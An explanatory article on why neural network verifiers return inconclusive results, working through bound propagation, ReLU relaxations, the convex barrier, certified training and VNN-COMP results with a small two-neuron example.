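# Why neural network verifiers return "unknown"

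## What does a verifier decide, and what does "unknown" mean?

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute that a trained network has a given property for every input in a set. Researchers have run verifiers on image classifiers, neural network controllers and networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft. A proof covers every input in the set, while testing covers only the inputs someone tried. A network that does well on a large sample can still fail on an input very close to one of the samples.

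Often, though, the verifier stops with neither a proof nor a counterexample. It may print "unknown", run out of time or crash. All of these results are inconclusive, and they have several separate causes. Telling the causes apart requires some knowledge of the question the verifier receives and how it searches for an answer.

### Networks, input sets and specifications

The standard case is the feedforward network, which passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write layer i as zᵢ = σ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where zᵢ₋₁ is the list of numbers from the previous layer, Wᵢ is a matrix of weights, bᵢ is a list of constants, and σ is a simple nonlinear function called the activation function. Training fixes the weights and constants, and the verifier takes them as given.

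Much of the verification literature focuses on the ReLU (rectified linear unit) activation function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(t) = max(t, 0). Everything else in a ReLU network is linear, so the whole network is a piecewise linear function, with kinks where the input to some ReLU crosses zero.

A property consists of an input set and a condition that the outputs must meet for every input in that set. The usual example is the robustness of an image classifier, a network that gives an image one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. For an image that the network classifies correctly, the input set contains every image made by changing each pixel value by at most some small amount ε. This set is a box around the original image, with one dimension per pixel value, and the property holds if the correct class keeps the highest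 score everywhere in the box. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 pixel values, so the box has 2³⁰⁷² corners, too many to check by sampling.

The specification is the formal statement of the input set and the condition on the outputs. The files of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), an annual contest between verifiers that began in 2020, state the reverse of the output condition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule that a specification defines a counterexample. For the image classifier, the file lists the limits on each pixel value and adds the condition that some other class gets the highest score. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) writes the same question as a single formula, which states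 that some x in the input set satisfies all the layer equations and violates the safety condition.

If such an input exists, the answer is SAT (satisfiable), and the network violates the property. If none exists, the answer is UNSAT (unsatisfiable), which proves the property.

A property's margin, the amount by which it holds at its worst input, also matters. The margin is negative if the property is false.

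### A network with two neurons

The following network has one input, two ReLU neurons and one output, and a reader can work it out by hand:

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x between −2 and 2.

When x ≤ −1, both ReLUs output 0, so y = 0. When x is between −1 and 0, only the first ReLU is active, and y = x + 1 rises from 0 to 1. When x ≥ 0, both are active, and y = (x + 1) − x = 1. The network's output therefore always lies between 0 and 1.

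A ReLU neuron is unstable if its input can be either negative or positive over the input set, so that the neuron is not a single linear function there. In the two-ReLU network, the first ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 3 and the second's from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable. Over a smaller input set, such as x between 1 and 2, both would be stable and the network would be the constant 1.

Three properties of this network cover the cases that matter:

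| Property | The specification describes | Margin | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| y above −0.6 | an x in [−2, 2] with y ≤ −0.6 | 0.6 | UNSAT |
| y above −0.1 | an x in [−2, 2] with y ≤ −0.1 | 0.1 | UNSAT |
| y above 0.1 | an x in [−2, 2] with y ≤ 0.1 | −0.1 | SAT: x = −1.5 gives y = 0 |

The lowest value of y is 0, so the properties "y above −0.6" and "y above −0.1" are both true. The second is harder to prove for a verifier that can only estimate the lowest output from below, because the estimate must come within 0.1 of the true value, compared with 0.6 for the first. The property "y above 0.1" fails for every x up to −0.9, which is more than a quarter of the input set.

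### Proof, counterexample, or neither

A verifier is sound if it never claims a proof of a false property. It is complete if it decides every instance it supports, given enough time and memory. Definitions of completeness vary a little. Liu and colleagues require that a complete solver never return "unknown". *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a description of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, whose developers claim only that it reaches a true or false result on ReLU networks "given enough time". The time condition matters because every actual run has a limit, and a complete tool that reaches its limit leaves the instance undecided, as an incomplete tool can.

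A run can end in a proof, a counterexample or neither. A counterexample is a concrete input, so anybody can check it by running the network. A proof of UNSAT is much harder to check independently, and Ladner and colleagues still list requiring tools to supply one as a longer-term goal. When two tools in the competition disagree, the organisers accept the SAT answer if and only if its counterexample is valid.

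A sound verifier must be allowed to return neither SAT nor UNSAT. It may have searched for a violating input and found none, while the output bounds it computed are too loose to rule one out. Returning UNSAT would then be a guess, which would make the tool unsound, and returning SAT would assert that a violating input exists when the tool cannot produce one. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of networks, calls this outcome a "don't know" state when the property is in fact true.

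Not every tool follows this. Liu and colleagues describe solvers that compute a set containing all the possible outputs along with some impossible ones, and that return "violated" if this set reaches outside the permitted region. The true outputs may still all lie inside the region, so a "violated" result without an input that demonstrates the violation is also inconclusive.

The competition's scoring discourages guessing. A correct answer earns 10 points, an inconclusive result earns nothing, and an incorrect answer loses 150, so a tool gains on average by guessing only if its chance of being right is above 15 in 16. One entrant, SobolBox, accepts some of that risk by design. It samples the network at many points and uses the results to estimate the range of the outputs. The samples can miss the extremes, so its developer describes its UNSAT answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

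*SoundnessBench* (2024), which introduces a set of test problems for verifiers, warns that implementation bugs can make a theoretically sound verifier unsound, and that these bugs are hard to catch when nobody can find a counterexample. Verifiers also usually reason about a full-precision model, while the deployed network may compute slightly different numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits that difference to mislead every sound verifier known to its authors.

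### The order of work

Most current verifiers follow much the same steps. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes them for α,β-CROWN, which came first in both tracks of the 2026 competition. The tool runs an attack, then computes bounds, then splits.

Before any of that, the verifier has to read the network and the specification. Some runs end at this step because the network contains an operation for which the tool has no rule, or because the tool cannot parse the form of the specification. Two tools had limits that a longer time limit would not remove. Agate, an early-stage entrant in 2026, could not process strict inequalities in a specification, or operations whose output shape depends on the input. SobolBox prints "unknown" for any network with more than 21,201 effective input dimensions, because its sampling method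 does not support more.

The tool then runs the attack, usually with projected gradient descent. It starts from a large batch of points in the input set, moves each one in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation, and returns any point that leaves the set to it. One violating input is enough to end the run with SAT. For the property "y above 0.1" on the two-ReLU network, a starting point below −1 is already a counterexample, and one between −1 and 0 moves down the slope until it becomes one. A starting point above 0 doesn't move, because the output is flat there and the gradient is zero. This happens in half of the input set, which is a good reason to start from many points.

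For the two true properties, the attack fails from every starting point because no counterexample exists. A failed attack doesn't prove that a property is true, so the tool then searches for a proof. If the attack missed a counterexample, no proof exists, and the tool may return "unknown" for a false property.

The third step is the root bound, which the tool computes before any splitting. The common technique is bound propagation, which passes linear or interval bounds through the layers to get guaranteed limits on the output. The tool loses no precision on stable neurons, but it must replace each unstable neuron with a relaxation, a simpler set that contains everything the neuron can compute, so the bound can fall below the true minimum. If the bound still clears the threshold, the tool has proved the property. If it doesn't, the relaxation may be too loose or the property may be false,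 and the tool cannot determine which from the bound alone.

Some tools stop at this point. One is SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered as a baseline in 2026. It runs an attack, computes bounds, and prints "unknown" if the bounds do not prove the property.

Other tools continue with branch and bound, which splits the problem into subproblems, bounds each one and discards those already proved. In the two-ReLU network, splitting at x = 0 makes the second neuron stable on both sides. α,β-CROWN also repeats its attack on the subproblems, where a counterexample may be easier to find. The run ends with UNSAT when no subproblems remain. It ends inconclusively if time or memory runs out first, and a property whose margin is zero or nearly zero can leave subproblems that the verifier never proves.

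How much the splitting adds depends on the problems. On the 2026 competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark, which has 200 robustness questions about two image classifiers, Ladner and colleagues report that SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN each found 33 counterexamples. α,β-CROWN also proved 127 properties, and SuperSimple proved none. These results somewhat overstate the benefit of splitting, because the benchmark's proposers had removed the cases that a basic form of bound propagation could already prove. On a malware classification benchmark with 150 instances, one tool proved 121 and the other 120.

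Time limits often reflect practical constraints more than the problem being verified. The competition caps each benchmark at six hours in total. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 questions about small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, so each question gets 116 seconds, although the original verification times ranged from seconds to days. Some questions still time out under longer limits. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, and 2,994 runs timed out.

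The competition gives zero points for a timeout, an error or a printed "unknown". In 2026, α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of the 3,373 regular-track instances, and the other 209 may include any of these outcomes.

An inconclusive result does not by itself show whether the property holds. *Vehicle* (2022), which connects verifiers to interactive theorem provers, notes that when an incomplete tool fails to prove a property, a counterexample may or may not exist. Inconclusive results on ACAS Xu can be checked because three verifiers decided all 186 questions and agreed that 139 of the properties hold and 47 do not. SuperSimple left 94 questions open, 85 about true properties and 9 about false ones. NeuralSAT left three open, all about false properties, and CORA left two open, both about true properties.

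## How can a true property fail to be proved?

A tool that relies on its root bound, as SuperSimple does, proves a property only if the relaxation gap (the distance from the true minimum down to the bound) is smaller than the margin. For the two-ReLU network y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), with x between −2 and 2, the gap must be below 0.6 to prove "y above −0.6" and below 0.1 to prove "y above −0.1".

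The gap depends on the network and on how the tool computes the bound. auto_LiRPA, the bounding library inside α,β-CROWN, offers interval bounds, CROWN, α-CROWN and a linear programming formulation, so a user can run all four on the same network. A reader can compute these bounds by hand for the two-ReLU network.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation needs the least computation of the four. It computes a lower and an upper bound on every neuron's value, layer by layer. To get the lower bound of a weighted sum, it uses the lower bound of each input with a positive weight and the upper bound of each input with a negative weight. If a ReLU's input lies between l and u, its output lies between max(l, 0) and max(u, 0).

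In the two-ReLU network, the first ReLU's input runs from −1 to 3, so its output lies between 0 and 3. The second ReLU's input runs from −2 to 2, so its output lies between 0 and 2. Since y is the first output minus the second, these intervals give it a lower bound of 0 − 2 = −2 and an upper bound of 3 − 0 = 3, but its true range is 0 to 1.

For y to equal −2, the first ReLU would have to output 0, which requires x ≤ −1, while the second outputs 2, which requires x = 2. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes this as the general weakness of interval bounds, which allow combinations of neuron values that are individually possible but cannot occur together.

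The same thing can happen at the output of a classifier. Suppose one class has the score x + 1 and another has the score x, with x between −2 and 2. The first class always leads by exactly 1. A verifier that bounds the scores separately finds that the first is at least −1 and the second at most 2, so it can prove only that the lead is at least −3. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) recommends subtracting one class's final-layer weights from the other's before computing any bound. In this example x then cancels and the bound is exact.

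### Triangles and lines

To do better, a method has to keep track of how each neuron's output depends on its input. Take an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, and call its output h. The triangle relaxation allows every pair (z, h) that satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The last condition is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The ReLU's graph is the two lower sides of the triangle, and the other points in the triangle are error because the ReLU cannot produce them. A stable ReLU needs no triangle, because its output is always z or always 0.

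*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that the triangle is the best convex relaxation of a single ReLU. (A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, which makes it easy to optimise over.) The triangle is tallest at z = 0, where its height is −ul/(u − l). This height is 0.75 for the first ReLU of the two-ReLU network and 1 for the second. A wider input range doesn't always give a taller triangle. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) compares a neuron with inputs from −2 to 18 and one with inputs from −4 to 4. Their triangles have heights of 1.8 and 2, so the neuron with the narrower range has the slightly taller triangle.

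A linear programming solver can take all the triangles together with the linear layers and find the lowest output that satisfies every condition, which is the exact minimum of the relaxed problem. This method is slow and makes poor use of graphics processors.

Zhang and colleagues' CROWN method needs much less computation. CROWN and DeepPoly, another method from the same period, both keep the triangle's upper line but replace its two lower sides with a single line, h ≥ αz, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. Every such line is a valid lower bound, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

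CROWN then works backwards from the output:

1. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons.
2. For a lower bound, it replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each neuron that has a negative weight with its upper line.
3. It substitutes the linear formula for the inputs of those neurons, which gives a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons, and repeats the last step.
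4. When only the network's input remains, it takes the lowest value of a linear function over a box. This means choosing the lower limit of every input with a positive coefficient and the upper limit of the others.

In the two-ReLU network, the first ReLU has weight 1, so its lower line α(x + 1) applies. The second has weight −1, so its upper line (x + 2)/2 applies. Therefore

y ≥ α(x + 1) − (x + 2)/2 = (α − ½)x + α − 1.

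Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 when u is at least as large as |l|, and to 0 otherwise, because this minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. For the first ReLU, u is 3 and |l| is 1, so α is 1 and the bound becomes y ≥ x/2. The lowest value of x/2 is −1, at x = −2.

The bound improves on −2 because both terms depend on x. One adds x and the other subtracts x/2, so they partly cancel. Li and colleagues, in their α,β-CROWN tutorial, say backward propagation is much tighter than intervals because it preserves the linear dependencies between neurons. But −1 is still too low. The bound reaches its minimum at x = −2, where the actual network gives y = 0. This point is a spurious counterexample, meaning that it violates the property only in the relaxed network.

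### Choosing the slope

The usual slope is a guess, and a poor one on this network. Fast-Lin, a method that preceded CROWN, makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. For the first ReLU this gives a slope of 0.75 and a bound of −0.75, which is better than CROWN's −1. On larger networks, CROWN's guess usually gives better results than Fast-Lin. Zhang and colleagues measured the largest perturbation each method could certify, averaged over 100 images. CROWN's average was 19 to 21% larger than Fast-Lin's on a four-layer network for handwritten digits and 26% larger on a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. But CROWN's rule sets the slope for each neuron separately, and the best slope depends on what the rest of the network does with that neuron's output.

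α-CROWN, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, introduced, searches for the slopes that give the best output bound. In the two-ReLU network only one slope matters for the lower bound, and the minimum over x works out to 3α − 2 when α is below 0.5 and −α when it is above. The best value is −0.5, at α = 0.5. At α = 0 the bound is −2, no better than intervals.

A real network has a slope for every unstable neuron, and α-CROWN improves them together by gradient steps. Since every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, the tool can stop after any step and still have a sound result. MathWorks' documentation page *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* says that α-CROWN needs more memory and time than CROWN. Its settings for those small networks use plain CROWN as the standard bound and offer α-CROWN as an "enhanced" option.

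The linear program over the triangles also gives −0.5. For a given x, the lowest first output is max(0, x + 1) and the highest second output is (x + 2)/2. Their difference is smallest at x = −1, where it is 0 − 0.5. The results match because, as Xu and colleagues explain, the slopes correspond to the dual variables of the linear program. The best slopes therefore reach the program's optimum as long as both methods start from the same limits l and u on each neuron's input.

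The upper bounds on y follow in the same way, with the lines swapped:

| Method | Lowest y | Highest y | "y above −0.6" | "y above −0.1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −2 | 3 | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| CROWN, usual slope | −1 | 2 | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| α-CROWN | −0.5 | 1.5 | proved | inconclusive |
| Linear program | −0.5 | 1.5 | proved | inconclusive |
| True range | 0 | 1 | true | true |

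α-CROWN proves "y above −0.6" at the root. The property "y above −0.1" is just as true, and all four methods fail on it. Giving α-CROWN more steps would not help, because −0.5 is the best that any slope can reach.

No sound bound can prove the third property, "y above 0.1", because the true minimum is 0 and a sound lower bound never exceeds it.

### Where the remaining 0.5 comes from

At x = −1, both ReLUs actually output 0. The relaxation also allows the second one to output 0.5, because the point (−1, 0.5) lies on the upper edge of its triangle. In the real network, the second ReLU outputs 0.5 only at x = 0.5, where the first outputs 1.5, so no x produces the pair (0, 0.5).

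Each triangle is the tightest convex set for its own neuron, so the imprecision comes from relaxing the neurons separately. The point (−1, 0.5) is an average of two input-output pairs of the second ReLU, (−2, 0) with weight ¾ and (2, 2) with weight ¼. The same weights give 0.75 for the first ReLU, which outputs 0 at x = −2 and 3 at x = 2. If the relaxation had to use the same weights for both neurons, y would be 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 at this point, which is above the true minimum. But the triangles constrain each neuron separately, so the first can take its exact value for x = −1 while the second takes an average over two distant inputs. Relaxations that cover several neurons together can rule out some of these mismatched combinations, and so can splitting.

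### How the gap grows with depth

The verifier needs l and u, the limits on a neuron's input, to draw that neuron's triangle. For the first layer, these come from the input box and are exact. For later layers, the verifier computes them from the relaxations of all the layers before, and any error makes the later triangles larger. Salman and colleagues describe the calculation as a sequence of subproblems for the lower and upper limits of each neuron, and note that a practical network can require millions of them.

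Adding a third ReLU to the running example shows the effect. It takes y as input, and the new output is v = y − ReLU(y). Since y is never negative, the new ReLU is always active and v is 0 for every x. With y's true range, a verifier would treat the ReLU as stable and compute v = 0 exactly.

With α-CROWN's limits, y lies between −0.5 and 1.5. The new neuron now looks unstable, so it gets a triangle with the upper line 0.75y + 0.375. Then v ≥ 0.25y − 0.375, and since y is at least −0.5, the bound is −0.5. With the interval limits, −2 and 3, the upper line is 0.6y + 1.2 and v ≥ 0.4y − 1.2. Even if the tool then uses the best slope for the first layer, so that y is again at least −0.5, the bound is −1.4. Using intervals throughout gives −5. The calculation that gives −1.4 uses the combination that auto_LiRPA lists as CROWN-IBP, with quickly computed intervals for the inner limits and backward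 propagation for the output.

Interval bounds get looser with depth even in a network without activation functions. For example, a layer might turn two numbers, a and b, into a + b and a − b. Two such layers return 2a and 2b, so if both numbers start between −1 and 1, the true range after ten layers is −32 to 32. The interval method gives −1,024 to 1,024, because it treats each layer's two outputs as unrelated and so doubles the range at every layer. CROWN is exact here because there are no activation functions to relax.

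Tools therefore use much of their computation on the inner limits. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* gives CROWN's running time as proportional to the square of the number of layers, because every layer needs its own backward pass. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes Luna, a tool that reduces this work by first running intervals through the whole network and then running CROWN only for the neurons that the intervals leave unstable. The other neurons already have exact lines, whatever their precise limits are. Tighter limits also show that some of the unstable neurons are stable, which removes their triangles.

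The inner limits also explain how α-CROWN can do better than a linear program. A linear program with fixed values of l and u can only find the best output bound for triangles of that size. α-CROWN can optimise the slopes that produce the inner limits along with the slopes for the output, so the triangles shrink. Xu and colleagues report that this sometimes gives tighter bounds than the linear program.

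### Curves, products and attention

Sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped functions that flatten out at both ends. A verifier bounds them above and below with straight lines, which it chooses by the sign of the input. Where the whole input range is positive, the curve bends downwards, so a tangent lies above it and the chord between the two ends of the range lies below it. Where the whole range is negative, the chord lies above and a tangent below. When the range includes both signs, CROWN draws the upper line through the curve's left end and tangent to the curve at a positive point, and the lower line through the right end and tangent at a negative point. It finds these tangent points by binary search.

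For tanh with an input between −2 and 2, the upper line touches the curve at an input of about 0.77 and has a slope of about 0.58. At an input of 2, the line reaches about 1.36, although tanh never exceeds 1.

A ReLU becomes exactly linear once the verifier knows the sign of its input, but linear bounds on a curved function such as tanh have some error on every range, however narrow. Zhang and colleagues found that the perturbations CROWN could certify on tanh networks were about half as large as on ReLU networks of the same size (0.012 against 0.026 per pixel on handwritten digits). The networks were trained separately, so some of the gap may come from differences in their actual robustness rather than from looser bounds.

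Products of two variables are harder to bound. Li and colleagues use the McCormick envelopes, which bound xy from below by two planes and from above by two more. Each plane is exact at three corners of the rectangle formed by the ranges of x and y. At the fourth corner, its error is the product of the widths of those ranges. If both ranges double, the error quadruples, whereas the height of a ReLU triangle only doubles when l and u double. Loose inner limits therefore increase the error faster for a product than for a ReLU.

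If both factors depend on the same input, the verifier also loses the connection between them. For example, suppose it treats x·x, with x between −1 and 1, as a product of two separate variables. The true minimum is 0. The two lower planes give −2x − 1 and 2x − 1, and each has a minimum of −3. Any weighted average of the two is also a valid lower bound, and an equal mix gives −1, which is only as good as the interval bound.

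Attention layers, the main component of transformer networks, contain several of these operations in a row. Each layer multiplies two vectors that both depend on the input to get a score for each pair of positions. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer multiplies these weights by other values that also depend on the input. The verifier uses the limits from each step to compute limits for the next, so the error from the first product enters the softmax, and the error from the softmax enters the second product.

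A verifier that bounds softmax weights separately also loses the constraint that they add up to 1. With two scores that each lie between −1 and 1, each weight lies between about 0.12 and 0.88, so the verifier allows both weights to be 0.88 at once, for a total of 1.76.

α,β-CROWN supports both softmax and matrix multiplication. It can therefore accept an attention layer, compute a sound bound and still be unable to prove a true property, which is a different failure from rejecting the network as unsupported.

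### How training changes the gap

The gap is a property of the weights as well as of the function that the network computes. The network ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) has two ReLUs and gives the same output as the two-ReLU network for every x. Its inner ReLU outputs between 0 and 2, so the outer one receives between −1 and 1 and outputs between 0 and 1. Plain intervals are therefore exact, and they prove both true properties at once. Both neurons are still unstable, so the number of unstable neurons alone does not determine the gap. (CROWN with its usual slopes gives −1 on this version, which is worse than intervals, and α-CROWN recovers the exact 0.)

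Training can push a network towards weights like these. In certified training, the training program computes a bound on the worst-case error over a small box around each training image and adjusts the weights to lower it. The usual alternative is adversarial training, which runs an attack on each image and trains on the result. It optimises only against the violations that the attack finds, and it does not optimise for tight bounds.

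Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) compared the two in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, using networks with the same seven-layer architecture. They first trained a "teacher" adversarially, then trained a "student" on a mixture of two objectives. One made the student's answers on attacked images match the teacher's answers on the clean ones, and the other lowered the student's interval bound on the worst case. In the table, "resists attack" means the percentage of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a strong standard attack. "Proved" is the percentage for which α,β-CROWN proved robustness.

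| Images and perturbation | Teacher: correct | Teacher: resists attack | Student: correct | Student: resists attack | Student: proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47 | 98.97 | 99.25 | 98.55 | 98.53 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 | 72.41 | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55 | 41.99 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78 | 33.16 | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 |

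For each teacher, the verifier proved none of the first 10 images within 1,000 seconds per image. Melis and colleagues record this as a certified accuracy of about zero, but ten images are weak evidence for that figure. If the verifier could prove 20% of all images, it would still prove none of ten about one time in nine. Even so, the contrast with the students is large. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the attack on the teacher failed for about 72% of images, and the verifier may be inconclusive on almost all of them. For the student, the attack and the proof both failed on only about 3% of images.

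In exchange, the students lose accuracy on unperturbed images. The drop is 0.2 percentage points on MNIST and almost 20 on CIFAR-10 at the larger perturbation, where the student classifies barely half of these images correctly.

Perhaps surprisingly, intervals work best as a training objective even though they are the loosest of the four bounds. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) confirm in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the best current methods all rely on them. Melis and colleagues point to earlier findings that tighter relaxations make the training objective discontinuous and harder to optimise, and that interval training, unlike training with tighter relaxations, produces networks in which bounds lose little precision as they pass through. Narrower intervals also cross zero less often, so fewer neurons are unstable when the verifier runs.

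Pure interval training, however, gave only 67.49% ordinary accuracy and 55.99% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and the student in the table is higher on both. Current methods therefore soften the interval objective. For example, SABR computes intervals over a smaller box around a point that an attack has found, and MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the interval loss and the attack loss. Neither objective is a true bound on the worst case, but this does not invalidate later proofs, because the verifier computes its own bounds from the finished weights.

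The gains from these refinements are less clear than the published figures suggest. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tuned each method automatically over the whole range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy, instead of comparing one chosen setting per method. They found that many published settings were poorly tuned and that recent progress was smaller than it had appeared, especially at larger perturbations. SABR generally did better where ordinary accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees.

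Putting too little weight on the interval objective can also reduce certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues trained student networks on TinyImageNet with eight weights on this objective, from 0.05 down to 0.0005. As the weight fell, ordinary accuracy and resistance to attack rose, but certified accuracy rose only at first and then dropped sharply.

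## How much can tighter relaxations recover without splitting?

For the two-ReLU network y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), no choice of slopes raises the root bound above −0.5, so this bound can't prove the true property "y above −0.1". The triangle relaxations that give this bound are already the tightest convex sets for the individual neurons, so a better bound without splitting requires a relaxation that relates neurons to each other or to their inputs.

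### The convex barrier

Salman and colleagues showed that this limit applies to any method that keeps the linear layers exact and bounds each neuron's activation function from below by a convex function and from above by a concave one, both depending only on that neuron's input. Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepPoly and the linear program over the triangles all fit this description, as do similar methods for sigmoid, tanh and most max pooling layers.

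None of these methods can beat the best relaxation of single neurons. Each one allows every point that the best relaxation allows, and usually more, so its lowest output can't be higher than the best relaxation's. For ReLU networks, the best relaxation is the linear program over the triangles, with each inner limit l and u computed by its own linear program. α-CROWN can improve on a linear program with fixed inner limits, but not on this one.

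Some methods instead work on a dual problem. They drop the equations that connect the layers and add a penalty for breaking them. Any choice of penalties gives a valid lower bound, so they search for the penalties that give the highest bound. Salman and colleagues prove that this bound equals the triangle relaxation's, even when the method starts from the original network with its exact ReLUs. The two are equal because the penalised problem separates into one minimisation of a linear function per neuron, and a linear function has the same minimum over a ReLU's graph as over the triangle around it.

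### The gap that remained after 22 CPU-years

The barrier would matter little if the best single-neuron relaxation were nearly exact in practice. To test this, Salman and colleagues solved it exactly for ReLU networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The experiments ran on 1,000 CPU nodes and took more than 22 CPU-years.

They compared the results with those of a fast method from the same class, a gradient attack, and an exact solver that represents each unstable ReLU by an integer variable and had a one-hour time limit. The table shows five of their tests on MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each figure is a percentage of the test images, and all columns include images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation.

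| Training | Perturbation | Attack succeeds | Not proved: fast method | Not proved: best single-neuron relaxation | Not proved: exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37 | 75.85 | 65.70 | 48.67 |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.17 | 13.40 | 10.04 | 5.78 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86 | 71.34 | 61.59 | 34.37 |
| Certified | 0.1 | 13.39 | 18.32 | 17.24 | 14.45 |
| Certified | 0.3 | 57.29 | 66.85 | 60.17 | 59.85 |

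On the adversarially trained network at 0.1, the fast method and the attack together left about 55% of the images undecided. The best relaxation reduced this to about 46%. The exact solver proved at least 27% of the images that the best relaxation could not, so the property held for those images and the relaxation was too loose to prove it.

On the certified network at 0.1, the exact solver finished every image, so we know why the other methods left some undecided. Together, the best relaxation and the attack left 3.85% of the images undecided. The relaxation was too loose to prove a true property for 2.79% of the images, and the attack missed a counterexample to a false one for the other 1.06%.

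A second experiment searched for the largest perturbation that each method could certify, on ten images per dataset. On MNIST, the smallest perturbation with which the attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the certified size for ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and less than 1.5 times for certified networks. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times the certified size for all networks. The attack may miss smaller perturbations that would also succeed, so some of this gap may come from the attack. Ten images per dataset is also a small sample.

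This 2019 result applies to methods that relax neurons one at a time. It does not limit relaxations that use more than a single neuron's own input and output.

### Several neurons at once

The two-ReLU network shows what a joint relaxation adds. Its two neurons output h₁ and h₂. As x runs from −2 to 2, the point (x, h₁, h₂) follows a bent line through (−2, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 3, 2). The convex hull of this line, the smallest convex set that contains it, is the tetrahedron with those four corners.

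A linear function on such a solid reaches its minimum and maximum at corners. The output h₁ − h₂ equals 0, 0, 1 and 1 at the four corners, so its bounds are 0 and 1. These bounds are exact, and the lower one proves "y above −0.1" without a split.

One face of the solid, the inequality h₂ ≤ ⅔h₁, is enough for the lower bound. It holds for every x in the input set and gives y = h₁ − h₂ ≥ ⅓h₁ ≥ 0. It rules out the pair h₁ = 0, h₂ = 0.5, which the triangles allowed at x = −1.

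The same argument works for any network with one hidden layer and a linear output, whatever the number of inputs, because the network can reach every corner of the hull. But the hull of a whole layer is usually too complicated to compute, so practical methods use small groups of neurons. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) describes k-ReLU, the first such method, which jointly constrains at most k unstable neurons from one layer.

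### One neuron and all its inputs

A neuron adds up many inputs before applying the ReLU, and the triangle relaxation uses only the sum. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) keep the separate inputs and derive the tightest convex relaxation of a neuron whose inputs lie in a box.

For example, a network can compute the maximum of two numbers a and b, each between 0 and 1, as b + ReLU(a − b). At a = b = 1 the ReLU outputs 0, but its triangle relaxation allows 0.5, so the upper bound on the maximum is 1.5 instead of 1. In this case, the inequalities of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues are ReLU(a − b) ≤ a and ReLU(a − b) ≤ 1 − b. Adding b to both sides of the second gives an upper bound of 1, which is exact.

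On the two-ReLU network, each neuron has x as its only input, so the method's new inequalities are the same as the triangle relaxation's and the bound stays at −0.5. k-ReLU tightens the bound on that network but not on the maximum, which has only one unstable neuron.

The number of upper inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and a neuron with ten inputs can have up to 1,260. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues avoid listing them all. Given a point in the current relaxation, their algorithm finds the inequality that the point violates most, or confirms that it violates none, in time proportional to the number of inputs. One version of their verifier adds these inequalities to a linear program as needed, and a faster one uses them as upper lines in bound propagation. They report that the fast version verified more cases than the best possible triangle-based method on a standard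 collection of test networks. They also prove that, at some points, the triangle's error exceeds that of the new relaxation by an amount proportional to the number of inputs.

### Semidefinite relaxations and cutting planes

A semidefinite relaxation starts from three conditions that together define the ReLU's output h for an input z: h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0. The last condition contains products of variables, which a linear program can't include. The relaxation therefore replaces each product with a new variable and requires the matrix of these variables to be positive semidefinite, as a matrix of products of actual numbers always is.

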